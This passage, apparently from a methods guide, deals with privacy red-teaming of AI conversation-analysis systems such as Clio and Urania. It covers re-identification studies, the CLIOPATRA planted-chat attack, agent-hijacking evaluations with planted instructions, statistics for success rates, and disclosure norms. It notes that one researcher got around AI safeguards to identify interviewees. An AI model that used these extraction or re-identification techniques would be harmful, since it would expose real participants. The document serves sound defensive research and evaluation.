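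AURA lost about a quarter of the fact pairs. With the eight standard attributes, readers could recover 95.1 percent of the facts about what people said, but only 75.3 percent of the facts about who they were. The rewritten hospital interviews would probably still show that nurses feared blame, but they might no longer show whether the nurses worked in small rural hospitals or large city ones. That loss would ruin a study comparing the two.

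All 53 transcripts were identifiable to begin with, so the rate of 6 in 53 does not measure the risk for a typical participant. With so few transcripts, the true rate for similar ones could be from about 4 to 23 percent. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee and do not claim that AURA will withstand future models. Several models in the October study came out after the ones they tested against, and identification rates can differ greatly between generations. Before any masking, GPT-4.1 mini with web search identified 42.0 percent of the people in the 143 mock interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released about 15 months later, identified 95.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. If an operator rewrites its store when better attacks appear, copies that someone has already extracted remain unchanged.

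## What a failed attack establishes

Suppose a red team spends two weeks attacking the summaries of the hospital interviews and identifies nobody. For this result to justify telling the participants that their interviews are safe, the team must have been skilled enough to find a leak, put in enough time and money, tried the kinds of attack that real intruders would try, and worked from a threat model that fits those intruders. If any of these conditions is false, the team might have missed a leak.

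### The Imperial College London audit

Before publishing the clusters from its pilot in August 2026, Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London audit them, because it hopes to open the system to more researchers. The team received the clusters and a version of Anthropic's threat model, and its task was to re-identify users or violate the threat model in some other way. It had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. Anthropic reports that the team re-identified nobody and found no violation.

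The audit team's skill is the easiest condition to check. The team came from the AI Security and Privacy Lab (2025), formerly the Computational Privacy Group, whose members have broken several commercial privacy systems. They attacked Diffix, a product that adds noise to database answers, by using the noise to infer private information. They also showed that Google's privacy guarantees for aggregated data from 300 million Maps users were incorrect. CLIOPATRA's lead author, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, had earlier written a paper with members of the group, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain why CLIOPATRA succeeded and the audit found nothing.

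Effort is harder to judge. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile, and at that rate $1,000 pays for 250 to 1,000 attempts. But Anthropic does not report how many clusters the team examined, how many people worked on them, or whether they asked for more credits.

The lab does not appear to have published its own account, so the public evidence is a few paragraphs by the company that commissioned the audit. They describe one method that partly worked and none that failed, so readers can't tell which other attacks the team tried. The team did not plant conversations or pose as a user's friends and colleagues, because these attacks were outside its remit. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether either would work.

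The audit also tested the clusters only after Anthropic's staff had reviewed them. In each study, the staff had redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the written clusters. Anthropic mostly explains these cuts as a way to avoid publicizing methods of bypassing Claude's safeguards, and does not report how many, if any, were for privacy. The result therefore doesn't show whether the automated layers would have passed without human review, which matters if Anthropic wants to run many more studies.

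#### The open-source project

The one pattern the team found was that when many people use the same software tool with Claude, the description of their cluster can repeat phrases unique to that tool. The team used such phrases to link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence.

Anthropic did not count this as a violation because the team could not link use of the project to an identifiable person, small group or organization. Anthropic also thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to surface this way, because many unrelated users would have to be using it and the pilot excluded business accounts.

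The first reason is sound because knowing that some Claude users work with a popular project doesn't expose any of them. The second is weaker because the minimum cluster size counts accounts, and employees of the same organization who use personal accounts for work would each count separately. Random sampling makes it unlikely that enough of them would land in one study to meet the minimum, but a cluster that met it could still consist of coworkers.

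In the hospital study, the same pattern could be a violation. If sixty nurses from one hospital described its error-reporting form, the cluster description might repeat the form's unusual wording. Anyone who had worked there would then recognize the hospital and know that its staff leave errors unreported.

Anthropic left the cluster as it was, but for future studies it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, have Claude repeat fewer distinctive phrases in its descriptions, and run the team's linking method on new releases itself. It also updated the threat model to classify identifying a widely used tool as short of a harm, with the team's finding as an example. The finding probably would not have counted as any of the four harms on Anthropic's list anyway, but readers would need the original document to be sure that the rules did not change after the test.

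The finding is also some evidence that the team could detect a leak. The team recognized a distinctive phrase that had survived the summaries, the automated privacy check and the human review, so it might have noticed a similar trace of a person. But this is only one case, and a popular software project is much easier to find online than a nurse.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose the hospital red team picks 100 participants at random, tries to identify each of them, and fails every time. If the attack works on a share p of all participants, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

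(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 failures, the bound is about 3 percent, so the attack might still work on about 60 participants in a study of 2,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures. Even that rate would mean 25 of the 250,000 conversations in one of Anthropic's pilot runs.

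A test of 100 people can miss a small leak. CLIOPATRA extracted the diseases of two of 100 invented patients when the copy of Clio held 100,000 chats. If 2 percent is the true rate, a team that repeated the attack on 100 new patients would have about a 13 percent chance of extracting no diseases (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

The bound also depends on what counts as an attempt. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from 5,000 real conversations. Because they checked clusters rather than conversations, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clusters. If the clusters averaged 50 conversations each, there were about 100 clusters and the bound is 3 percent, compared with the 0.06 percent that dividing by 5,000 would give. Outsiders can't calculate a bound for the Imperial audit because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts.

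### Attempts that fail together

The 3/n rule assumes that attempts are independent, but one team's attempts rarely are. The team uses the same software and ideas each time, so a single wrong assumption can make every attempt fail.

For example, RAG-Thief rarely got GPT-5.1 to copy in LeakDojo, while *Pirates of the RAG* nearly always did. A team that had only RAG-Thief could send thousands more queries and estimate its success rate very precisely, but still not know that a different wording gets the model to copy almost every time.

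Suppose the 100 attempts on the hospital participants consist of five methods, each tried on 20 people. The people may be a fair sample, but the team tested only five methods. Even if it had drawn those five at random from everything an intruder might try, up to 45 percent of all methods could still work. In practice, teams try the methods they know, so a second team with a different background would probably add more than another two weeks of work by the first.

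Choosing targets deliberately can make a failure more informative. A good team starts with the people who look easiest to identify, and if it fails on them, it would probably fail on the rest. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to targets chosen this way, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the team chose them.

### A release that leaks on purpose

An operator can measure how well a team finds leaks by giving it a control release, a set of outputs in which the operator has planted leaks. For the hospital study, the operator could interview volunteers who agree to let the team look for them. They have to be real, because an intruder can't find an invented nurse on the internet. Some of the planted descriptions would include a job title and an employer, and others only an unusual event. The operator would mix them with the genuine clusters without telling the team how many were planted.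 It would also add clusters it knows are harmless, to see how often the team raises a false alarm.

If the team finds a share s of the planted leaks, and real leaks are about as hard to find, the chance that it misses all of L real leaks is (1 − s)ᴸ. With 20 planted leaks, the same clean result on the genuine clusters can be strong or weak evidence:

| Planted leaks found | Chance of missing five real leaks | Most real leaks compatible with a clean result (95% bound) |
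|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 10 of 20 | 3% | 4 |
| 4 of 20 | 33% | 13 |

These figures treat s as exact, although 20 planted leaks give only a rough estimate of it. They would also be misleading if the planted leaks were easier to find than real ones, so the operator should plant leaks of varying difficulty and report the results for each level separately.

Anthropic does not describe a control release in the Imperial audit. It could make one by running volunteers' conversations through a copy of the system that has no minimum cluster sizes or privacy check.

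Annamalai and colleagues in effect ran such a test on Clio's automated auditor, which passed all 163 of their leaking clusters. By the 3/n rule, it probably catches fewer than 2 percent of such clusters, so its approval is almost no evidence that a cluster doesn't leak this way.

A team can also learn more from a failed attack by measuring how close it came to succeeding. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) simulates an intruder who matches clinical summaries that omit names against a database of candidates. For each summary, the method produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a stated level of confidence, such as 95 percent. A shortlist of three is a warning even if the intruder's first guess is wrong, and the provider can withhold the summary or redact more of it. A long shortlist offers only limited reassurance, because a real intruder with more background knowledge might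 shorten it.

### Proof instead of testing

Testing covers only the attacks that somebody tries, but a mathematical proof can also cover attacks nobody has invented yet, provided that the system meets the proof's assumptions. For published summaries and statistics, such proofs are usually based on differential privacy.

A differentially private system adds random noise, so its output varies from run to run. Imagine running it on the hospital interviews with and without the nurse's transcript. The system M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of outputs E,

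Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. Apart from δ, taking part can't make any published result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the nurse gave an interview. Ignoring δ, ε limits how sure the output can make the attacker:

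| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief after seeing the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The limit holds whatever the other records contain and however much the attacker knows about them, even if the attacker planted them all.

### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a system from Google Research that does much the same job as Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it summarizes each conversation and turns the summary into a vector. The remaining steps are different:

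1. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The system adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small. In the others, a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common ones.
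3. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

Unlike Clio's privacy protections, Urania's privacy guarantee does not depend on models following instructions. In Urania, an instruction hidden in a chat can change which cluster the chat joins and which five keywords it contributes, but the model that writes the cluster's description never receives that instruction.

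With an ε of 1 for the keyword counts, the noise typically changes each count by about seven. If only the nurse's interview contributed "blood thinner", the noise would hide whether the true count was one or zero. A keyword from sixty interviews would probably still be detectable.

The noise also removes much of what researchers want to know. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The ε values below are totals, including 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list:

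| Total ε | e^ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

Reducing ε from 17 to 5 cut the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. The strictest setting, ε = 5, removes nearly all the topics but still allows a 148-fold change in likelihood.

The surviving descriptions can be vague or wrong. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, but gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect human readers would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

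The hospital researchers would probably lose even more, because the noise does not shrink with the dataset. An error of seven matters much more in a cluster of 80 interviews than in one of 800 chats. Newer methods may lose less. Both *SHIP* (2026) and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) use versions of Urania as a baseline to improve on.

Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately rather than to each person. If a user has ten conversations in the data, their combined limit is e^(10ε), so an ε of 1 gives that user the protection of an ε of 10.

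#### A weak test of a strong claim

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own system, Urania, and the simplified Clio. They ran each on sets of up to 100 invented conversations, and half the runs included one sensitive conversation about health. The attacker tried to identify those runs by measuring how closely any summary resembled the sensitive conversation. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania with ε = 21 and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

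The simplified Clio served as a control, and the attack barely detected a leak there either. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance typically shifts an AUC by about 0.04, so the experiment can't reliably distinguish 0.53 from 0.58. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might do better against either system, and CLIOPATRA has since done much better against a copy of Clio.

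*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for Google's image generator, Nano Banana, and cites the attack's result as evidence that the method protects privacy. The proof is a better reason to trust Urania than this test is, but how much protection it guarantees depends on ε.

### CLIOPATRA against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues ran CLIOPATRA against a simplified copy of Urania. To create a worst case, they put every possible disease on the keyword list and had the system describe even the smallest clusters. They measured the attack's precision:

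| Models running the copy | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

The noise sometimes adds a disease that no chat in the cluster mentioned, so the attacker can no longer trust the description. At ε = 25, this made the attack far less reliable. An attacker who knew five symptoms, as in the test of Clio's auditor, could guess from those alone and be right about half the time, roughly matching the best result here.

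A better attacker could combine the two sources by discarding any disease that doesn't fit the known symptoms, so the figures may understate what Urania leaks at ε = 25.

The formal guarantee at that level is extremely weak:

e²⁵ ≈ 72,000,000,000

Under the guarantee, a description can be up to 72 billion times as likely with the target's chat in the data as without it. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit only constrains descriptions that would appear in fewer than one in 72 billion runs without the chat. The attacker who started with a 1 percent suspicion could become more than 99.9999 percent sure, and the guarantee would still hold. At ε = 50, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

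The measured protection is still real. The guarantee limits the worst case for any data and any attack, while the experiment tested one attack on one kind of data, and the noise happened to disrupt it. The fixed keyword list also keeps out anything that isn't on it, such as an API key, whatever the value of ε. But the evidence for safety at ε = 25 comes from the attack's poor performance, not from the proof, so it depends on the skill, effort, coverage and threat model behind the attack, as the Imperial audit does.

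Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values of ε mainly to compare their results with those of Clio's auditor, and warn that these values would probably be inadequate in practice. Desfontaines is more encouraged by the result at ε = 25, and a value that large seems to him necessary for reasonably useful summaries. He accepts that some systems may not need differential privacy, but wants designers to explain why if they don't use a provable method.

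An earlier attack on Apple's data collection shows that a large ε can be a practical problem too. Apple used differential privacy to collect data from iPhones and Macs. In Annamalai's paper with members of the Imperial group, the attacker sees a user's noisy data from several collections and infers which group of items the user prefers. The researchers concluded that such attacks are a concern for systems like Apple's that use a large ε, and called for more technical safeguards.

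## Reporting the results

Readers can weigh a red team's skill, effort and threat model only if the report states them. Red teams often lead instead with the attack success rate, the share of attempts they judged successful. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates what a whole country thinks. What the rate estimates depends on the rule for success, the range of targets an attacker might choose, and the attacker's resources and constraints.

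### Comparing two success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two quantities are alike enough to compare. For example, if more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not be a reason to prefer the new drug.

Suppose the hospital researchers are choosing between two systems. One vendor reports that testers extracted a whole chunk with 4 percent of their queries, and the other reports that testers learned a private fact about 30 percent of the participants. The researchers can't tell from these figures which system is safer, because a system that rarely reveals a whole chunk might still reveal a private fact about every participant.

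A mismatch between two rates is harder to notice when they have the same name. The study that introduced Generation Exploitation, a method for getting chatbots to answer harmful requests, reported a success rate of 89 percent, compared with 31 percent for an older method. But the 89 percent came from collecting 392 responses to each request and picking the most promising, while the 31 percent came from only one response to each. If a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of giving a harmful response each time, 392 responses will include at least one about 98 percent of the time.

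The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures what the team says it measures. A poor choice of targets can make a rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten requests that another study had classed as banned political activity, and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A red team would make the same mistake in an extraction test if its list of secrets included public information, such as the hospital's visiting hours.

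An unreliable judge also distorts the rate. If the judge catches only some of the real leaks and flags some harmless answers, then on average

measured rate = (share of leaks caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent. The judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each, but makes different kinds of mistakes. These error rates fit their example:

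- system A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46 percent
- system B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60 percent

System B appears to leak much more, but the judge's errors account for the whole difference. A red team can estimate the two error rates for each system by checking its judge against human readers, then solve the formula for the true rate. It should do the same for each attack, since some attacks produce garbled answers that judges tend to mistake for successes.

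When leaks are rare, it is safer for people to check every answer the judge flags. Suppose 0.5 percent of 2,000 answers contain a leak, and the judge catches 90 percent of leaks but also flags 3 percent of harmless answers. The judge would flag about 69 answers, and only nine of them would contain a leak.

One confirmed copy of the nurse's interview is enough to show that a leak is possible, so a red team that only wants to know that doesn't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism.

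### Repeated attempts

An attack that seldom works on the first try may work often if the attacker keeps trying. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 5 percent and K = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The formula applies to one target at a time, so a team that knows only the average success rate can't predict the effect of repetition. In each of these three imaginary archives, the average chance of success on one try is 5 percent:

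| How the risk is spread | Interviews that leak at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|
| Every interview has a 5 percent chance of leaking on each try | 64% |
| Half have a 10 percent chance, and the others never leak | 44% |
| One in 20 leaks every time, and the others never leak | 5% |

A red team therefore has to repeat the attack on each target and report the results for one try and for many.

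*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports the effect of repeating attacks that make AI agents follow planted instructions. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent when testers repeated the attacks. If every target had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, two attempts would have reached about 82 percent, so some targets probably resisted however often the testers tried.

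A setting that barely affects the success rate on one try can greatly affect it over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of responses from Meta's Llama 2. At all but the highest settings, about 20 percent of harmful requests succeeded on one try. But the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance each time.

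They also repeated plain requests, with no special attack, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one try succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks scored 88 percent on the same model, though in another team's tests with a different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent success may therefore come from repeated tries. A red team that gives its attack 50 tries should also make the plain request 50 times and report both results.

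### One exercise, four headlines

Suppose the hospital researchers interview 50 nurses four times each, which gives 200 records. A red team sends ten queries about each record, 2,000 in all, and 60 of the answers each reveal a private fact that only one record supports. Those 60 answers draw on 40 records from 30 nurses. Using public sources, the team also works out the names of three nurses.

| Counted by | Result | Headline |
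|---|---|---|
| Query | 60 / 2,000 = 3% | 97 percent of attacks failed |
| Record | 40 / 200 = 20% | One interview in five leaked |
| Person | 30 / 50 = 60% | Private facts leaked about most participants |
| Person identified | 3 / 50 = 6% | Attackers named three participants |

All four headlines are true. The rate per query is the easiest to manipulate, since adding 2,000 hopeless queries would cut it to 1.5 percent without protecting anyone. It is still useful to an operator deciding how many queries to allow each user. For a privacy claim, the rates per person should come first, because the participants are the ones who could be harmed. The query budget, here 40 per nurse, should appear beside those rates, because a larger budget would probably expose more people. The gap between CanaryBench's rates per canary and per cluster also came from a change of denominator.

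CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 AI models. They found at least one attack that worked on each model, so the share of models successfully attacked was 100 percent. That figure does not show the large differences between models in how many attacks succeeded.

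The denominator also affects the uncertainty. If the 50 nurses are a random sample, 30 leaks out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 46 to 72 percent. For 60 leaks out of 2,000 queries, the same method gives a range of 2.3 to 3.8 percent, which is too narrow. Forty queries about the same nurse are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 40 queries about different nurses. The team can allow for this by drawing 50 nurses at random from its results, with repeats, recalculating the rate, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of those rates gives a more realistic range.

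### What a report needs

A reader who wants to compare, repeat or challenge a result needs the following details. The last column applies the list to Anthropic's account of the Imperial College London audit:

| What to report | Why it matters | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | A new model or more random answers can change the result | The tested clusters are public, so others can study the same output |
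| Attacker's access | A pass covers only attackers who can do no more than the testers could | The published clusters and a threat model |
| Budget | More tries usually find more leaks | Two weeks and $1,000 in credits, with more on offer, but not the team's size or spending |
| Test data | Invented records may leak more easily than real ones | Clusters from real conversations, after staff review |
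| Success rule | A "leak" could be a copied chunk or an inferred fact | Four listed harms, in a version updated after the test |
| Guessing baseline | An attacker can get some answers right without the system | None, but there were no identifications to compare with it |
| Denominator | The same leaks can give 3 percent or 60 percent | Not given |
| Uncertainty | A small test can miss the true rate by a wide margin | Not given, and impossible to calculate without a denominator |
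| Judge error | A judge can make a safe system look leaky, or the reverse | No error rate, but reasons for one borderline decision |
| Failed approaches | Readers can see which attacks the result covers | None described |
| Examples | Readers can check whether they agree with the success rule | One, an open-source project that Anthropic does not name |
| Limits of the claim | Readers may otherwise apply the result to untested attackers | Excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system and the security of its infrastructure |

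A page listing the methods the team tried, the number of targets and the hours spent would fill most of the gaps in Anthropic's account without exposing any users.

The terms of publication also matter, because the operator usually pays for the test. Anthropic let its three research partners publish inconvenient findings, and limited its own review to user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential information and accuracy. It doesn't describe its terms with the Imperial team. A red team with the same freedom as those partners should say so in its report, so that readers can put more trust in a clean result.

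An attacker that can decline to answer may answer only the easy cases, so the baseline has to cover the same cases. Annamalai and colleagues did this for the 17 patients whose diseases their attacker named on the copy of Clio running Claude. The attack was right for all 17, while guessing from the known facts alone was right for four (23.5 percent), so these patients were not especially easy to guess.

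A team should also report how it developed its attack. If it writes 50 versions, tries them all on the same 20 participants and reports only the best, some of the apparent success will be luck. The team can avoid this by using one group of participants to choose a version and another to measure its success.

The report also needs to include a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success rates were often ambiguous and that the code often left out the calculations. The logged data for their case study were not detailed enough to reanalyze, so they had to run new experiments.

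### Official guidance

The newest official guidance, a draft NIST published in January 2026, includes a section on analyzing and reporting results. It supports several items on this list, but most of it is for other kinds of tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that don't go beyond the evidence. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers only benchmarks that software runs and scores, and that CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

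NIST's later *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* covers the statistics in more depth. It warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can depend on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance and misstate the uncertainty. In the hospital example, for instance, four different rates could all be called the "attack success rate". NIST's most recent draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a general method for designing an assessment around an organization's goals. Its comment period ended in October.

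Ten governments and government bodies, including the US, the UK and the EU, cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), excludes both red teaming and the interpretation of results, but much of its advice still applies here. It advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgment on a representative sample, and to record each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect.

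It also separates how evaluators score outputs from how they produce them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A fair comparison of extraction therefore uses one success rule for all systems and the strongest attack the team can find for each, because the same wording can work on one model and fail on another, as it did in LeakDojo.

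The closest guidance to the list comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, Version 1.0, as its newest document on the subject. The manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026, has eight phases, including one for evaluation and reporting. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, names four of the measures in that phase: attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. Pass@k covers repeated attempts, and recall and false-positive rate can describe a judge's errors. NeuralTrust doesn't mention a guessing baseline or a count per person, so a red team testing for extraction would have to add both.

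The manual also has a post-test phase, in which the team turns each successful attack into a check the operator can rerun. This is a good reason to give the operator the full attack, even if the public report leaves it out.

The government guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) covers red teaming, with separate steps for testing individual prompts, testing the whole system, keeping records and analyzing the results.

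An international standard is still some way off. ISO/IEC, the joint program of two international standards organizations, began work on a technical specification for AI red teaming in April 2025. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a project rather than a finished document. A working group has also drafted a companion document on text-based AI systems, which is meant to cover how to interpret and document results.

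### Telling the operator

A red team that finds a leak should tell the operator before the public, so that the operator has a chance to fix it. Annamalai and colleagues reported the CLIOPATRA attack to Anthropic even though they had tested it only on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic replied promptly. It questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice, but acknowledged the general risk and listed the defenses it was exploring. These included restricting access to the system and improving the filtering of sensitive content in the short answers about each chat and in the cluster descriptions.

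Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because filters miss some private details and an attacker can disguise the attack. They published Anthropic's response along with their objections to it. This is more useful to readers than only saying that they had notified the company, because it shows where the two sides disagree.

Li's case was harder because the interviews were already public. Li sent Anthropic the method, the results and a few of the matches so that it could check them. She suggested taking the transcripts down, telling the participants what had happened and asking for their consent again. Anthropic changed the dataset's description to make clear that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. By January 8, 2026, about five weeks after Li first wrote, it had taken no further action.

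Reporting a leak does not guarantee that the people affected will hear about it. An operator that commissions a red team can settle this in advance by agreeing with the team on who will inform participants, how soon, and what happens if they disagree about whether a finding counts as a leak. The operator is usually better placed to inform participants, because it may already have their contact details, which the red team would have to look for.

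### Handling recovered personal data

A successful test can create a privacy risk. If a tester extracts a nurse's interview and works out her name, the tester's laptop now holds a record linking the two that may not have existed anywhere else. Sending that record to the operator creates another copy and may give the operator information it didn't have.

The easiest way to avoid this is to use invented people, as Annamalai and colleagues did. When the test needs real people, the team should stop once it has enough evidence to confirm a leak. A tester who has copied three of an interview's 30 chunks doesn't need the rest to show that copying works.

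The team needs detailed records, but a complete log of a successful attack contains everything the attack recovered. The team can therefore keep two sets of records. The first lists the result and the judge's score for each attempt, with a code for the target, and is enough to recalculate every rate in the report. The second contains the recovered text and any names. The team keeps it in a restricted store and deletes it once the operator has confirmed the findings. Examples in the public report can use an invented record that leaks in the same way.

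The public report should omit names even when the team is confident of a match, because the match may be wrong, and publishing a correct one would reveal the person's identity to attackers.

### How much of the method to publish

Li explained the two main steps of her method, the number of interviews and how she checked the matches, but withheld her prompts, her code and the details of how she got around the AI models' safeguards. She judged that publishing a warning would do more good than harm, because the tools were widely available and attackers might already have found the method.

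Annamalai and colleagues published much more than Li did, including the exact text of their planted chats. Their test used invented patients, and an attacker would still have to get chats into a real study. Li's test involved real scientists whose interviews anyone could download. Complete instructions would have worked on those interviews immediately, and no update could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

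There is a good case for publishing more than Li did. Other researchers can't repeat her search exactly, so they can't tell how much her six matches depended on her particular prompts. Operators of similar archives can't run her test on their own transcripts before releasing them. If attackers could easily find the method, as Li argues, withholding the details probably protects people mainly from attackers who make little effort.

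Private disclosure also informs only the operator that receives it. Annamalai and colleagues believe that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable to the same general kind of attack, though they haven't tested any. Those companies and their users learned about the problem from the published paper.

Annamalai and colleagues chose to test Clio partly because Anthropic had published its prompts, while the other companies had not documented their systems well enough to copy. If only the most open company faces outside tests, readers may conclude that its system leaks the most. An operator that wants credit for safety should therefore publish enough for others to build a test copy.

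A red team can nearly always publish its success rule, counts, baseline and judge's error rates, because these help readers check the result without helping anyone repeat the attack. The team should decide separately whether to publish the exact wording of an attack, based mainly on whether the operator can still protect the people in the records. If the operator can fix the system, the team can publish the wording after the fix or an agreed deadline. If the records are already public, the team can share the wording privately with researchers and operators of similar archives.

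The agent-hijacking competition's organizers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. They sent each lab the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the UK and US government institutes that study AI security.
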